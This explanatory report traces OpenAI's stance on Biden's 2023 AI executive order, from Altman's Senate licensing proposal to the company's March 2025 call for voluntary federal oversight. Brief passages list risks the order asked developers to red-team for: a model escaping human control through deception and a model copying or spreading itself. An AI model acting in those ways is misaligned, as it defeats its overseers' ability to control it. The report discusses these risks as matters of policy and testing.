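# OpenAI's public reaction to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and its position after the order was revoked

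## What the 2023 order required and what OpenAI had asked for before it

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The order gave US federal agencies instructions on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it concerned the government's own work, but one short passage placed a duty on companies building the largest AI models. That duty would very likely have applied to OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT.

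Commentators often say that OpenAI endorsed the order and pledged to help carry it out. The significance of such an endorsement would depend on what the order required of the company and what the company already wanted. By October 2023, OpenAI had publicly stated its policy preferences more than once, and on the largest question they went further than the order. In May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed to the Senate that a new agency license the most capable models.

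### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution or because Congress has delegated it. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes a valid order as having the force of law until Congress, a president or a court voids or revokes it. A president can therefore use an order to set agencies to work at once, and to bind private companies where an existing statute covers them, but a successor can generally cancel it.

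The 2023 order mostly assigned work to the federal government. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities, across eight policy areas that ranged from safety and civil rights to visas for AI specialists. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, or testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). That description suits the order as a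 whole but fits section 4.2 poorly.

### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require reports from the companies. The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct or question private industry for national defense. That is why the section's stated purpose was to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for defense and critical infrastructure.

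The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what the order called dual-use foundation models, so a company could have to report on a model that did not exist yet. The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that were trained on broad data and usable in many contexts. They also had to be very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or easy to modify so that they would be. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Adding safeguards for end users did not exempt a model.

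Such a company had to give the federal government three kinds of information, on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training activities, including the physical and digital security around the training process;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, and how the company protected them from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, with an account of what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

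The third item came in two versions. Once NIST had written its guidelines, companies were to report how their models performed in relevant tests based on them. Until then, they had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. Because of the word "any", a company that had run no test on one of those subjects had no result to submit. Neither version set a minimum score for models.

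The same subsection also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Section 4.2(c) ordered a proposed rule that would require US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. That rule concerned cloud providers more than OpenAI.

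### The thresholds, and where GPT-4 stood

The secretary of commerce was to decide which models and clusters these duties covered, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. Until then, the reporting requirement applied above compute thresholds set in the order, measured in arithmetic operations on whole numbers or decimals.

| What the duty covered | Interim threshold |
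|---|---|
| AI models in general | more than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center with internal networking above 100 gigabits per second |

A cluster exactly at the third threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general model threshold. Real training runs are slower than this, and at 40 percent of the maximum the same run would take about 29 days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster at full speed would reach it in about 17 minutes. The order therefore applied to far smaller models if they were trained on genetic or similar data.

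GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023 as its most advanced system, appears to have fallen below the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. Harris and Jaikaran report researchers' estimates that no model to date had been trained with that much computation, and that GPT-4 was just under the threshold. These are outsiders' estimates, and "just under" is imprecise, but OpenAI's next models could have crossed the threshold even if GPT-4 was well below it. If GPT-4 had used only a fifth of the threshold, or 2 × 10^25 operations, a successor trained with ten times as much computation would have used 2 × 10^26, twice the threshold.

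The requirement therefore did not cover the models OpenAI was then selling, but it would cover those the company could be expected to build next. The drafting is slightly awkward, since the threshold refers to a model that "was trained" with more than a set amount of computing power, while the duty extends to training that a company has only planned. Still, it is clear enough that the government wanted to know about frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, before they were finished.

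### What the order left out

The reporting requirement did not make companies obtain a license to train a model or the government's permission to release one. A developer that had filed its reports could go ahead even if the red-team results in them were poor. The order's safety provisions came closest to stricter control when they told the secretary of homeland security to study AI's potential to help make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The secretary's report to the president was to include nonbinding recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of the models concerned.

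The order created no new liability either. Under section 13, it gave nobody a right enforceable in court against the United States "or any other person". Someone harmed by an AI product could not sue its maker for breaking the order and had to rely on existing law. Enforcement of even the reporting duty was uncertain. In *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, asked how the government would enforce the order at all.

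Some of this restraint probably reflects the limits of what an executive order can do. CSIS said the administration relied on executive powers because Congress could not agree on legislation. The Defense Production Act offered a legal basis for demanding information. A general licensing system for AI would have needed a legal basis too, and in May 2023 Senator Lindsey Graham had said that no statutory schemes existed to protect consumers from AI. The order's omission of licensing is therefore weak evidence that the White House had considered and rejected OpenAI's proposal.

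### What OpenAI had asked for

Altman made that proposal on May 16, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In his opening statement, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*, a rush transcript of the hearing, he suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". Under questioning he became more definite. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, has Senator John Kennedy asking each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman gave three:

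1. a new agency to license AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw a license;
2. safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers;
3. audits by independent experts, who would judge whether a model complied with the standards.

The proposal amounted to pre-release approval, since a model that failed the tests could not be released. But when Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, Altman replied that it was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for models approaching artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time to reach. Like the later compute threshold, the proposal would have left OpenAI's existing products largely unaffected.

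Altman's answers to Graham about liability were vaguer and did not propose a rule. Graham asked whether a person harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue the company, and Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. When pressed, he said that companies should bear clear responsibility. He also said that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from suits over what their users post.

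AI companies had not agreed on this position. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, sat beside Altman and opposed a new agency. She preferred rules for particular uses of AI that existing regulators could enforce. Altman's view on this question was closer to that of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, who wanted a safety review before wide release, modeled on drug regulation.

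OpenAI repeated the central idea of Altman's Senate testimony in a written filing on June 12. A filing is better evidence of a company's considered view than answers given to senators quickly and under some pressure to agree. In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), OpenAI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, that it supported developing registration and licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models. Developers "could be required" to hold a license before creating a model likely to exceed those already shown to be safe, and the license could carry conditions such as risk assessment before release and strong security.

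The rest of the filing was more cautious than his testimony. In May he had said he would require independent audits, but in June OpenAI wrote that outside assessments "may be increasingly valuable" and listed unresolved questions about who should conduct them and against what standard. It said only that it could be appropriate to consider disclosure and registration of training runs. It asked that any such system protect the information companies handed over, and that new rules for highly capable models preserve fair competition.

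In the same filing, OpenAI saw a role for voluntary commitments by itself and other companies before new laws took full effect, on subjects such as pre-release testing, content provenance, and trust and safety. In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading AI companies made such commitments to the White House. Breaking one would not in itself have been illegal. CSIS describes the October order as building on these commitments, and the order instructed the State Department to encourage allies to support similar ones abroad.

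### Where the two met

The order came closest to OpenAI's filing on disclosure. OpenAI had called its need for computing resources on a unique scale "a promising basis" for placing extra expectations on companies like itself, and the order used computation to decide who had to report. The order went somewhat further than the filing by requiring disclosure of training runs, which OpenAI had only suggested considering. It also differed from Altman's testimony, in which the trigger was what a model could do. Computation is much easier to measure than capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for danger.

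Altman had singled out self-replication as a capability to test for, and the order's list also included it. A bad result would have stopped the release under his plan, but the order only required the company to report it. The July promises also concerned testing before release, whereas the interim reporting rule covered only tests that a company had chosen to run. The reporting requirement did not include independent audits, although the order directed NIST to start work on guidance for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities.

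The order also required less labeling than Altman had supported. He had told Hirono that it would be "a great policy" to make clear in all contexts that a generated image was generated. The order called for a Commerce Department report on labeling and detection methods, followed by guidance for federal agencies, but it did not require AI companies to label generated content.

OpenAI already had much of the material the order required companies to report. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman said that the company had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release, with outside red-teamers probing for disinformation and weapons-related information. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had made a preliminary evaluation of whether the model could carry out certain autonomous actions. OpenAI kept the weights of its most powerful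 models within the company and its partner Microsoft. If it handled its next model the same way, the order would add an obligation to tell the government about work it was already doing. A licensing agency like the one Altman had described could have refused to let OpenAI build that model.

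## What OpenAI said in public in October and November 2023

OpenAI's only response to reach print on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed the order, was one sentence. A spokesperson emailed it to Fortune magazine, and Jones (2023) quoted it that afternoon in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong*. In November, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, Altman talked about regulation at two events in San Francisco. Press accounts of those events report his general views on regulating AI but no comments on the order.

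### The email to Fortune

The spokesperson wrote that OpenAI was "grateful" to Biden, Vice President Kamala Harris and their administration. The email credited them with leadership and with efforts to see that the federal government "harnesses the potential of AI" and that all Americans benefit.

That fits most of the order, which gave tasks to federal agencies, but the spokesperson mentioned neither safety tests nor the reporting requirement, which would bind OpenAI. The requirement was already being discussed that day. Early in the article, Jones described the duty to share test results. Jones also quoted Neil Serebryany, chief executive of the AI security company CalypsoAI, who said this was the first executive order he had seen that "actually has a legal requirement". The quoted sentence from OpenAI does not name the order, but Jones presents it as one of the "largely positive" responses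 to the order that Fortune had received.

OpenAI's courteous email to the magazine, sent within hours of the signing, is weak evidence that the company either opposed the order or supported any particular provision. The order ran to more than 100 pages, according to *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, Casey Newton's eyewitness report on the signing for the newsletter Platformer, and a press office answering a reporter on the same day has good reason to be brief and gracious. Jones may also have quoted only part of the email. OpenAI had little cause to object to disclosure, which it had called worth considering in its June filing.

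OpenAI thanked the administration for its "leadership", which implies general approval. The usual account says that the company endorsed the order's direction, which is defensible if "endorsed" means no more than that. It also says that OpenAI pledged to work with agencies on carrying out the order, but the quoted words only express gratitude for what the government had done and contain no commitment. OpenAI does not appear to have published a fuller statement on the order that autumn.

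### What other companies said

The White House (2023) published a page of praise for the order on October 31. It quotes members of Congress, unions, advocacy groups and industry, but not OpenAI. Jones names four companies that had made voluntary commitments to Biden in July: Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of these four, only Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, appear on the page.

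Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, came closest to the pledge that people attribute to OpenAI. He called the order "another critical step forward in the governance of AI technology", said that it built on the July commitments, and looked forward to "working with U.S. officials" to realize the technology's "power and promise". He had just said that AI could lower costs and improve services for the federal government, which buys software from Microsoft. His statement about working with officials can be read as an offer to help agencies use AI at least as easily as an offer to help them supervise it.

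Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, was more guarded. He wrote that Alphabet was still "reviewing" the order and was confident that its existing practices would align with the order's principles. He added that "we'll continue working together" to maximize AI's potential for good, which committed Alphabet to little beyond what it was already doing. Both men mentioned the order and some form of joint work, but OpenAI's spokesperson, as quoted, mentioned neither.

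Some smaller companies were much more enthusiastic. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, called the order the "gold standard" for regulating AI at the time. Digimarc, a digital watermarking company, said it "fully supports" the administration's actions and highlighted the order's provisions on watermarks. The White House therefore had plenty of explicit endorsements to choose from, and OpenAI's polite email would have added little.

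OpenAI's absence from the page shows little by itself. The White House labeled each entry as a tweet or a statement, and its staff may never have seen an email to a reporter. They did keep adding entries after October 31, since one is dated November 1.

Other parts of the industry were hostile. The Washington Times (2023) reported on signing day that the order was "under fire from Big Tech and free-market advocates", who feared it would smother innovation, and cited the trade group NetChoice. OpenAI's thanks were clearly friendly by comparison, although the company had said nothing specific.

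### A promise to governments, made in England

Near the end of that week's AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, OpenAI agreed to let governments check its models for safety risks before their public release, according to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed the same non-binding agreement.

The order had companies report the results of their own tests. The agreement went further by having governments do the testing, but it was weaker in that a company could break it without breaking the law.

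The same week, the United States announced plans for an AI safety institute under the Commerce Department, so an American agency would probably do some of this work. People who remember OpenAI promising in late 2023 to cooperate with the government may be thinking of Bletchley Park or the July commitments, or may be attributing Microsoft's words to OpenAI, but none of these was a promise by OpenAI to help carry out Biden's order.

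### Altman's remarks in November

On November 7, Altman appeared at the Commonwealth Club of San Francisco with Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO, Algorithmic Justice League founder call for responsible and equitable AI* (2023) reports that Buolamwini argued that governments should step in because their interest should be the public interest. Altman said that OpenAI had been calling for regulation, "I think the first and loudest out of any company". He added, "We absolutely need the government to play a role here."

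Platformer partly supported Altman's boast. It also credited him with pushing "early and loudly" for regulation, though it gave the same credit to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. But Altman was describing how often and how early OpenAI had asked for rules, and a company can ask for regulation while disliking a particular rule. The order was eight days old when he spoke, but the student newspaper did not report him saying that it was what OpenAI had wanted. Emily Tianshi, a student in the audience, complained that Altman talked "as if he didn't have direct control" over the harms that worried him.

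He was more specific about timing a week later, on a panel with executives from Meta and Google at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bloomberg's *Altman Says 'Heavy Regulation' on AI Not Needed Yet, But Will Be* (2023) dates the panel to Wednesday, November 15, but Mollman's *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (2023) dates his appearance to the day before OpenAI removed him, which would be November 16.

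"We don't need heavy regulation here or probably for the next couple generations," Altman said. He added that "maybe we do want some collective supervision" once a model could match the output of a whole company, country or world. Bloomberg summarized him as saying that big regulatory changes would be needed "soon", which is hard to reconcile with the words it quotes.

The two November remarks are compatible. Altman had told senators in May that licensing was not meant for the models of the day, and a person can call for regulation early but want the heavier rules to come later. The change was mostly in emphasis. In its June filing, OpenAI had not said which future generation of models should be the first to need a license. In November Altman suggested that at least two more generations could pass before heavy regulation was necessary, and he then proposed "collective supervision", a much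 vaguer idea than a licensing agency.

Altman's remark is also hard to apply to the order, because the order's reporting requirement would probably cover OpenAI's next generation of models. If he considered mandatory reports heavy regulation, he was disagreeing with the order. More likely he meant licensing and considered reports light regulation, but he did not say so.

The capability Altman described would also come much later than the ones that concerned the White House. A model might help non-experts make biological weapons, one of the order's examples, long before it could do the work of a whole company. A government that waited for Altman's condition would accept those earlier risks without heavy regulation.

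### Did the order serve OpenAI?

Some critics thought the order was meant to favor OpenAI. They accused the company of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. The most prominent of these critics was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In posts on X that Platformer quotes, he wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" and that their "fear-mongering campaigns" would leave a small number of companies in control of AI.

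Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning research division, similarly told the Australian Financial Review that certain large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. LeCun had an interest in the dispute, since Meta released its Llama models openly. His posts were about the companies' lobbying rather than the order's final text, since he wrote them the weekend before Biden signed it.

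Dylan Dean, a software engineer who advocates decentralized technology, applied the charge to the order itself on November 5. In the Washington Examiner's *Biden's AI executive order slams small entities* (2023), he called the order an early Christmas present for Altman. He argued that large corporations could easily file the required reports, but that smaller firms often fine-tune open models, training them a little further for a particular task. The order did not specify whether the original training counted toward the threshold. If it did, a small firm might cross the threshold after doing little computing of its own. Dean also noted that the order told the secretary of commerce to ask for input on the risks of fine-tuning, which he took as a sign of what was coming.

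The main reply is that no existing model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, the order's threshold, as Platformer noted, and that a company that crossed it only had to report. OpenAI and its largest competitors would therefore be the first to bear the burden, and any company that could pay for such a large training run could also pay for the reporting.

Dean's fine-tuning example does not work well for the models that existed in 2023. If the original developer of an open model had used 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, a small firm could add almost 9 × 10^25 more before it had to report, even if the count were cumulative. That is almost nine times the original computation, and fine-tuning normally takes a small fraction of it. Mistral 7B, one of the two models Dean names, has about seven billion parameters, too few to meet the order's definition, which began at tens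 of billions.

His objection works better as a warning about the future. Once a developer openly released a model above the threshold, a cumulative count could cover everyone who modified it. That would have been a real defect, although the secretary of commerce had the authority to change the technical conditions.

A related worry was that a fixed threshold would cover far more companies as computing got cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run at the threshold would cost one thirty-second as much after ten years. Another worry was that reporting requirements might turn into permit requirements over time. These are reasonable fears about regulation in general, but they depend on later decisions that the order did not make, and Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

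Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive and a board partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, foresaw that problem in *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He wrote that presidents routinely reverse each other's orders, and he compared innovating under such rules to building a product under the constant threat of a reorganization.

The evidence that OpenAI influenced the order is stronger than the evidence that the order hurt its rivals. In May 2023 Altman signed a public letter that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)* quotes the analyst Gregory Allen as saying it was "really difficult to overstate" the letter's effect on Washington, and treats the order as a further result. Platformer concluded that the industry was being regulated "largely on its own terms",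 with more paperwork but no real hurdles.

That complaint differs from Dean's because rules can be lenient toward OpenAI without being harsh on its smaller competitors. These rules were lenient toward nearly everyone. When Platformer asked Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, whether the government had taken a view on open models, she said it was "watching to see what happens" and praised open source for driving innovation. The opening section of the Federal Register text lists stifled competition among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse.

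The accusation of regulatory capture fits Altman's Senate proposal much better than it fits the order. A licensing agency could have kept a new competitor out of the market, or delayed it while OpenAI sold models that were already approved, and the order created no such agency. Altman said in December 2024 that the country should not do anything to "impede our smaller companies" (Pringle, 2024), but he said this a year later, after Trump had won the election, so it is weak evidence of his aims in 2023. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that, even after the order was revoked, OpenAI and Anthropic faced criticism that the regulation they supported could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up.

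## What OpenAI told federal agencies in 2024 and in March 2025

OpenAI cooperated with the federal government while the 2023 order was in force. In February 2024 it advised NIST on how to test AI models, and in August it agreed to give a government institute access to its major new models before release. In March 2025, less than two months after Trump revoked the order, it asked the new administration for a purely voluntary arrangement that would also protect companies from some state laws.

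### The response to NIST

To carry out its tasks under the order, NIST asked the public for advice on testing AI, labeling AI-generated content and setting international standards. NIST lists more than 200 responses. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic all sent responses dated February 2, 2024, so a reply was routine for a large AI company. The request did not cover the reporting requirement in section 4.2, and OpenAI did not raise it.

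OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. The company applauded NIST's interest in them and described its own experiment on biological weapons, which randomly assigned biology experts and students to two groups. Both groups could use the internet and any other non-AI source, but only one could use GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in information about creating a biological threat, and that the effect was too small to be conclusive.

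Based on this work, OpenAI told NIST that testers should measure a model's risk against what people can already do without it. It said they need both specialists in the dangerous subject and AI experts who know how to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI also wanted NIST to consider the high cost of trials with human subjects when designing standards.

Comparing a model with existing resources suits a developer, because a model that repeats what a search engine already provides counts as adding little risk. It is still a sensible method, and the order's concern with models that help non-experts make weapons implied a similar comparison. The harder problem, which OpenAI acknowledged, was that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would significantly increase the danger. A company could therefore run a careful trial and still not know whether the result should stop a release.

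On red-teaming, OpenAI mainly discussed its use of outside specialists, who sometimes received models before the company had added safeguards. It wrote that red-teaming alone is "not a sufficient risk measurement exercise" because it does not establish how likely or severe a harm is. It also said that models change after release, and suggested using red-teamers' discoveries as starting points for larger and more systematic tests.

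OpenAI did not connect this to the reporting requirement. If it was right, though, officials reading companies' red-team results would learn what could go wrong with a model but not how much to worry about it. OpenAI presented this limit of red-teaming as a reason to want better tests.

The last topic was how to trace AI-generated images. OpenAI went through three methods and found weaknesses in each:

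- a watermark hidden in an image may not survive cropping or resizing;
- a classifier, a model trained to recognize AI-generated images, makes mistakes in both directions;
- signed metadata, a record of origin attached to the file, is easy to remove, and social media platforms commonly strip it by default.

OpenAI had announced in January that it would attach such metadata to images from its DALL·E 3 model, and it planned to offer outside partners a classifier for the same model. OpenAI did not ask for a labeling rule. Altman had favored clear labels in his Senate testimony, but the technical problems described in the filing suggest that such a rule would be hard to enforce.

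OpenAI also wrote that it was "eager to work with NIST and the AI Safety Institute" on measuring risk. That statement is much closer to the pledge people attribute to the company than anything in its October 2023 email to Fortune. But it came three months after the signing and concerned technical work on testing and provenance rather than the order as a whole. SC Media reported that OpenAI also joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium that month to help with guidelines for testing and risk management.

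### The testing agreement of August 2024

On August 29, 2024, the government announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST after the order. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would work with the companies to study the models' capabilities and risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart.

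This went further than the reporting requirement in one way, because the institute could now examine the models itself. But NIST didn't mention a minimum score or a power to delay releases, and Altman's 2023 licensing proposal had implied both.

NIST said that the evaluations would build on the order and on the companies' earlier voluntary commitments. By the summer of 2024, OpenAI was therefore helping with work that the order had started, and the agreement is good evidence that it was willing to do so. But NIST quoted only the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, and nobody from OpenAI, so the agreement is weak evidence of what the company thought of the order.

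### The draft reporting rule

The mandatory part of the order moved more slowly. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. BIS later described the survey as mandatory in the Federal Register (2024) but did not name the companies. OpenAI was an obvious candidate, and if it received the survey, it had to answer. The Defense Production Act generally keeps such answers confidential.

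BIS proposed a permanent system in September. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the rule would help the government "keep pace with new developments in AI technology". It would have worked as follows:

1. Each quarter, a company would notify BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or acquiring a computing cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months.
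2. BIS would send questions on the subjects in the order, including security, model weights and red-team results.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The draft kept the order's general threshold for models but raised the networking speed that defined a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also appears to have eased the worry about small firms that fine-tune large open models, because the duty applied to anyone "conducting any AI model training run" above the threshold. A firm would probably have had to count only its own run.

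BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) still objected that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comment on the draft, though it may have filed one with the department without announcing it. The lack of a public comment is more notable than its silence about reporting in February, because BIS was asking specifically about the reporting duty that would bind OpenAI. It is still unclear whether the company objected. It may have found the rule tolerable and seen little reason to comment, or disliked it and left a trade group to make the argument.

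The rule never took effect, as far as the public record shows. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that the proposed rulemaking and the duty to submit safety test results stopped on January 20, 2025.

### The revocation, and no word from OpenAI

Trump revoked the 2023 order on the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 revoked orders and memoranda, with the AI order near the end. Its opening section criticizes diversity programs, open borders and climate policy but does not mention AI.

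Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan toward that goal, and told them to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that hindered that goal, as far as the law allowed.

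When the order was revoked, agencies had already finished many of the reports and recommendations it called for. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP that these would probably remain unless agencies replaced them. OpenAI's testing agreement was voluntary, so the revocation did not by itself end it.

OpenAI appears to have made no public comment on the revocation, for which there are several possible reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that even some of Trump's most enthusiastic supporters in the technology industry were unsure what would come next. OpenAI also had business with the new administration. That same week, Trump backed Stargate, a project by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build $100 billion worth of computing infrastructure. OpenAI might therefore have kept quiet whether it regretted or welcomed the order's end.

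About a week before the revocation, OpenAI published its *Economic Blueprint*, a set of policy proposals for the United States. In a later summary, the company said its principles included freedom for developers in exchange for following "clear, common-sense technical standards" and "being held accountable when they don't". Soon after the revocation, OpenAI said that its proposals to the Trump administration came largely from this document. If so, the company settled on much of its new position after Trump won the election but before he revoked the order.

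### The submission of March 2025

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) collected public comments for the AI Action Plan. Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the company's 15-page submission on March 13 (Lehane, 2025). It opens with a quotation from Trump's new order and does not name Biden's.

OpenAI's first proposal is headed "Preemption", which means federal law overriding state law. AI companies would get relief from state legislation in return for working with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" to keep it informed about risks and new capabilities. The Commerce Department would oversee the arrangement and give companies a single "front door" to the government, perhaps by "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute".

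Under OpenAI's proposal, federal bodies would test models on secure government premises, check foreign models for back doors and coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models. They would also give American companies classified intelligence about threats. Lehane listed dangers including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which had also appeared in the 2023 order.

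Companies that took part would find it easier to win government contracts, including for national security projects, and would get strong protection for the information they shared. They would also receive "liability protections including preemption" from state regulations on frontier model security. OpenAI cited the example of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed the previous September.

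It is hard to tell how much state law OpenAI wanted to override. That passage covers only rules on the security of frontier models, but earlier on the same page Lehane offered companies relief from "the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states. Those bills dealt with many other subjects, including discrimination by AI systems. Overriding only the rules on frontier model security would have left most of them alone, but the broader request could have removed nearly all state regulation of AI.

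The exemption would also pressure companies to join, even though participation would be legally voluntary. A developer that stayed out would apparently remain subject to state rules that its participating competitors could ignore, so refusing could be expensive.

The administration could offer testing, intelligence and contracts under existing powers, but it could not grant the central benefit in the exchange, preemption of state laws, by itself. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preempting existing or future state laws "will require an act of Congress".

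In the same submission, OpenAI also wanted the government to protect companies' ability to train models on copyrighted works under fair use. On export controls, it wanted to keep Biden's three-tier system for AI chips but admit more countries to the top tier. On infrastructure, it asked for public financing, faster permits and new power lines for data centers.

### The submission beside the 2023 order

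| | 2023 order | OpenAI's March 2025 submission |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Mandatory reports from developers above the threshold | Voluntary cooperation |
| What government receives | Training plans, security details, red-team results, and the location and power of large clusters | Information on risks and capabilities from companies that join, and a chance to test models on federal premises |
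| What companies receive | No reward for reporting | Threat intelligence, easier contracting, protection for shared information and limits on liability |
| State law | Left in place | Participants exempt from state rules on frontier model security, if Congress agrees |
| Defense Production Act | Legal basis for demanding reports from AI companies | Priority orders for data centers' power equipment |

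In the last row, OpenAI wanted the government to use the same law in a very different way. Lehane suggested using it to designate orders for gas turbines, transformers and similar data center equipment as "rated orders", which suppliers generally have to fill before ordinary ones. OpenAI was comfortable with federal compulsion when it applied to equipment makers and helped AI companies build faster.

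OpenAI also suggested one obligation for its own industry, "requiring AI companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities", as a way to create research labs tied to local industries. The submission contains no comparable requirement on safety.

As in the Biden years, OpenAI wanted federal experts to test advanced models for national security risks. It also suggested adapting the AI Safety Institute, which was losing staff to mass firings at the time. These proposals suggest that OpenAI still wanted Washington involved in AI safety. But any duty to tell the government about a model before releasing it had disappeared.

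### Had OpenAI reversed itself?

On the day of the submission, Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, that Altman had "begged for AI regulation many times" but that "times have changed". OpenAI now wanted protection from state AI bills. The article clearly implies a reversal, though it does not use the word.

The request about state laws does not prove the point by itself, because a company can consistently want one national set of rules while objecting to fifty state ones, and Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023. Meyer even agreed that the industry "rightly fears" a complicated patchwork. But OpenAI did not propose binding federal safety rules to replace the state ones. If Congress had granted the whole request, a developer that joined the program would have had fewer safety obligations than before.

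The comparison with the licensing plan in Altman's Senate testimony is more damaging. The submission includes no licensing or audits. It includes technical standards, which the government would help develop, but no requirement that models meet them before release.

OpenAI asked for looser rules even though, by its own account, the condition for stricter ones was much closer than before. In 2023, Altman had tied licensing to models approaching artificial general intelligence, and Lehane now told the White House that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence". This weakens a possible defence that OpenAI had always meant licensing for later, as Altman had stressed in 2023.

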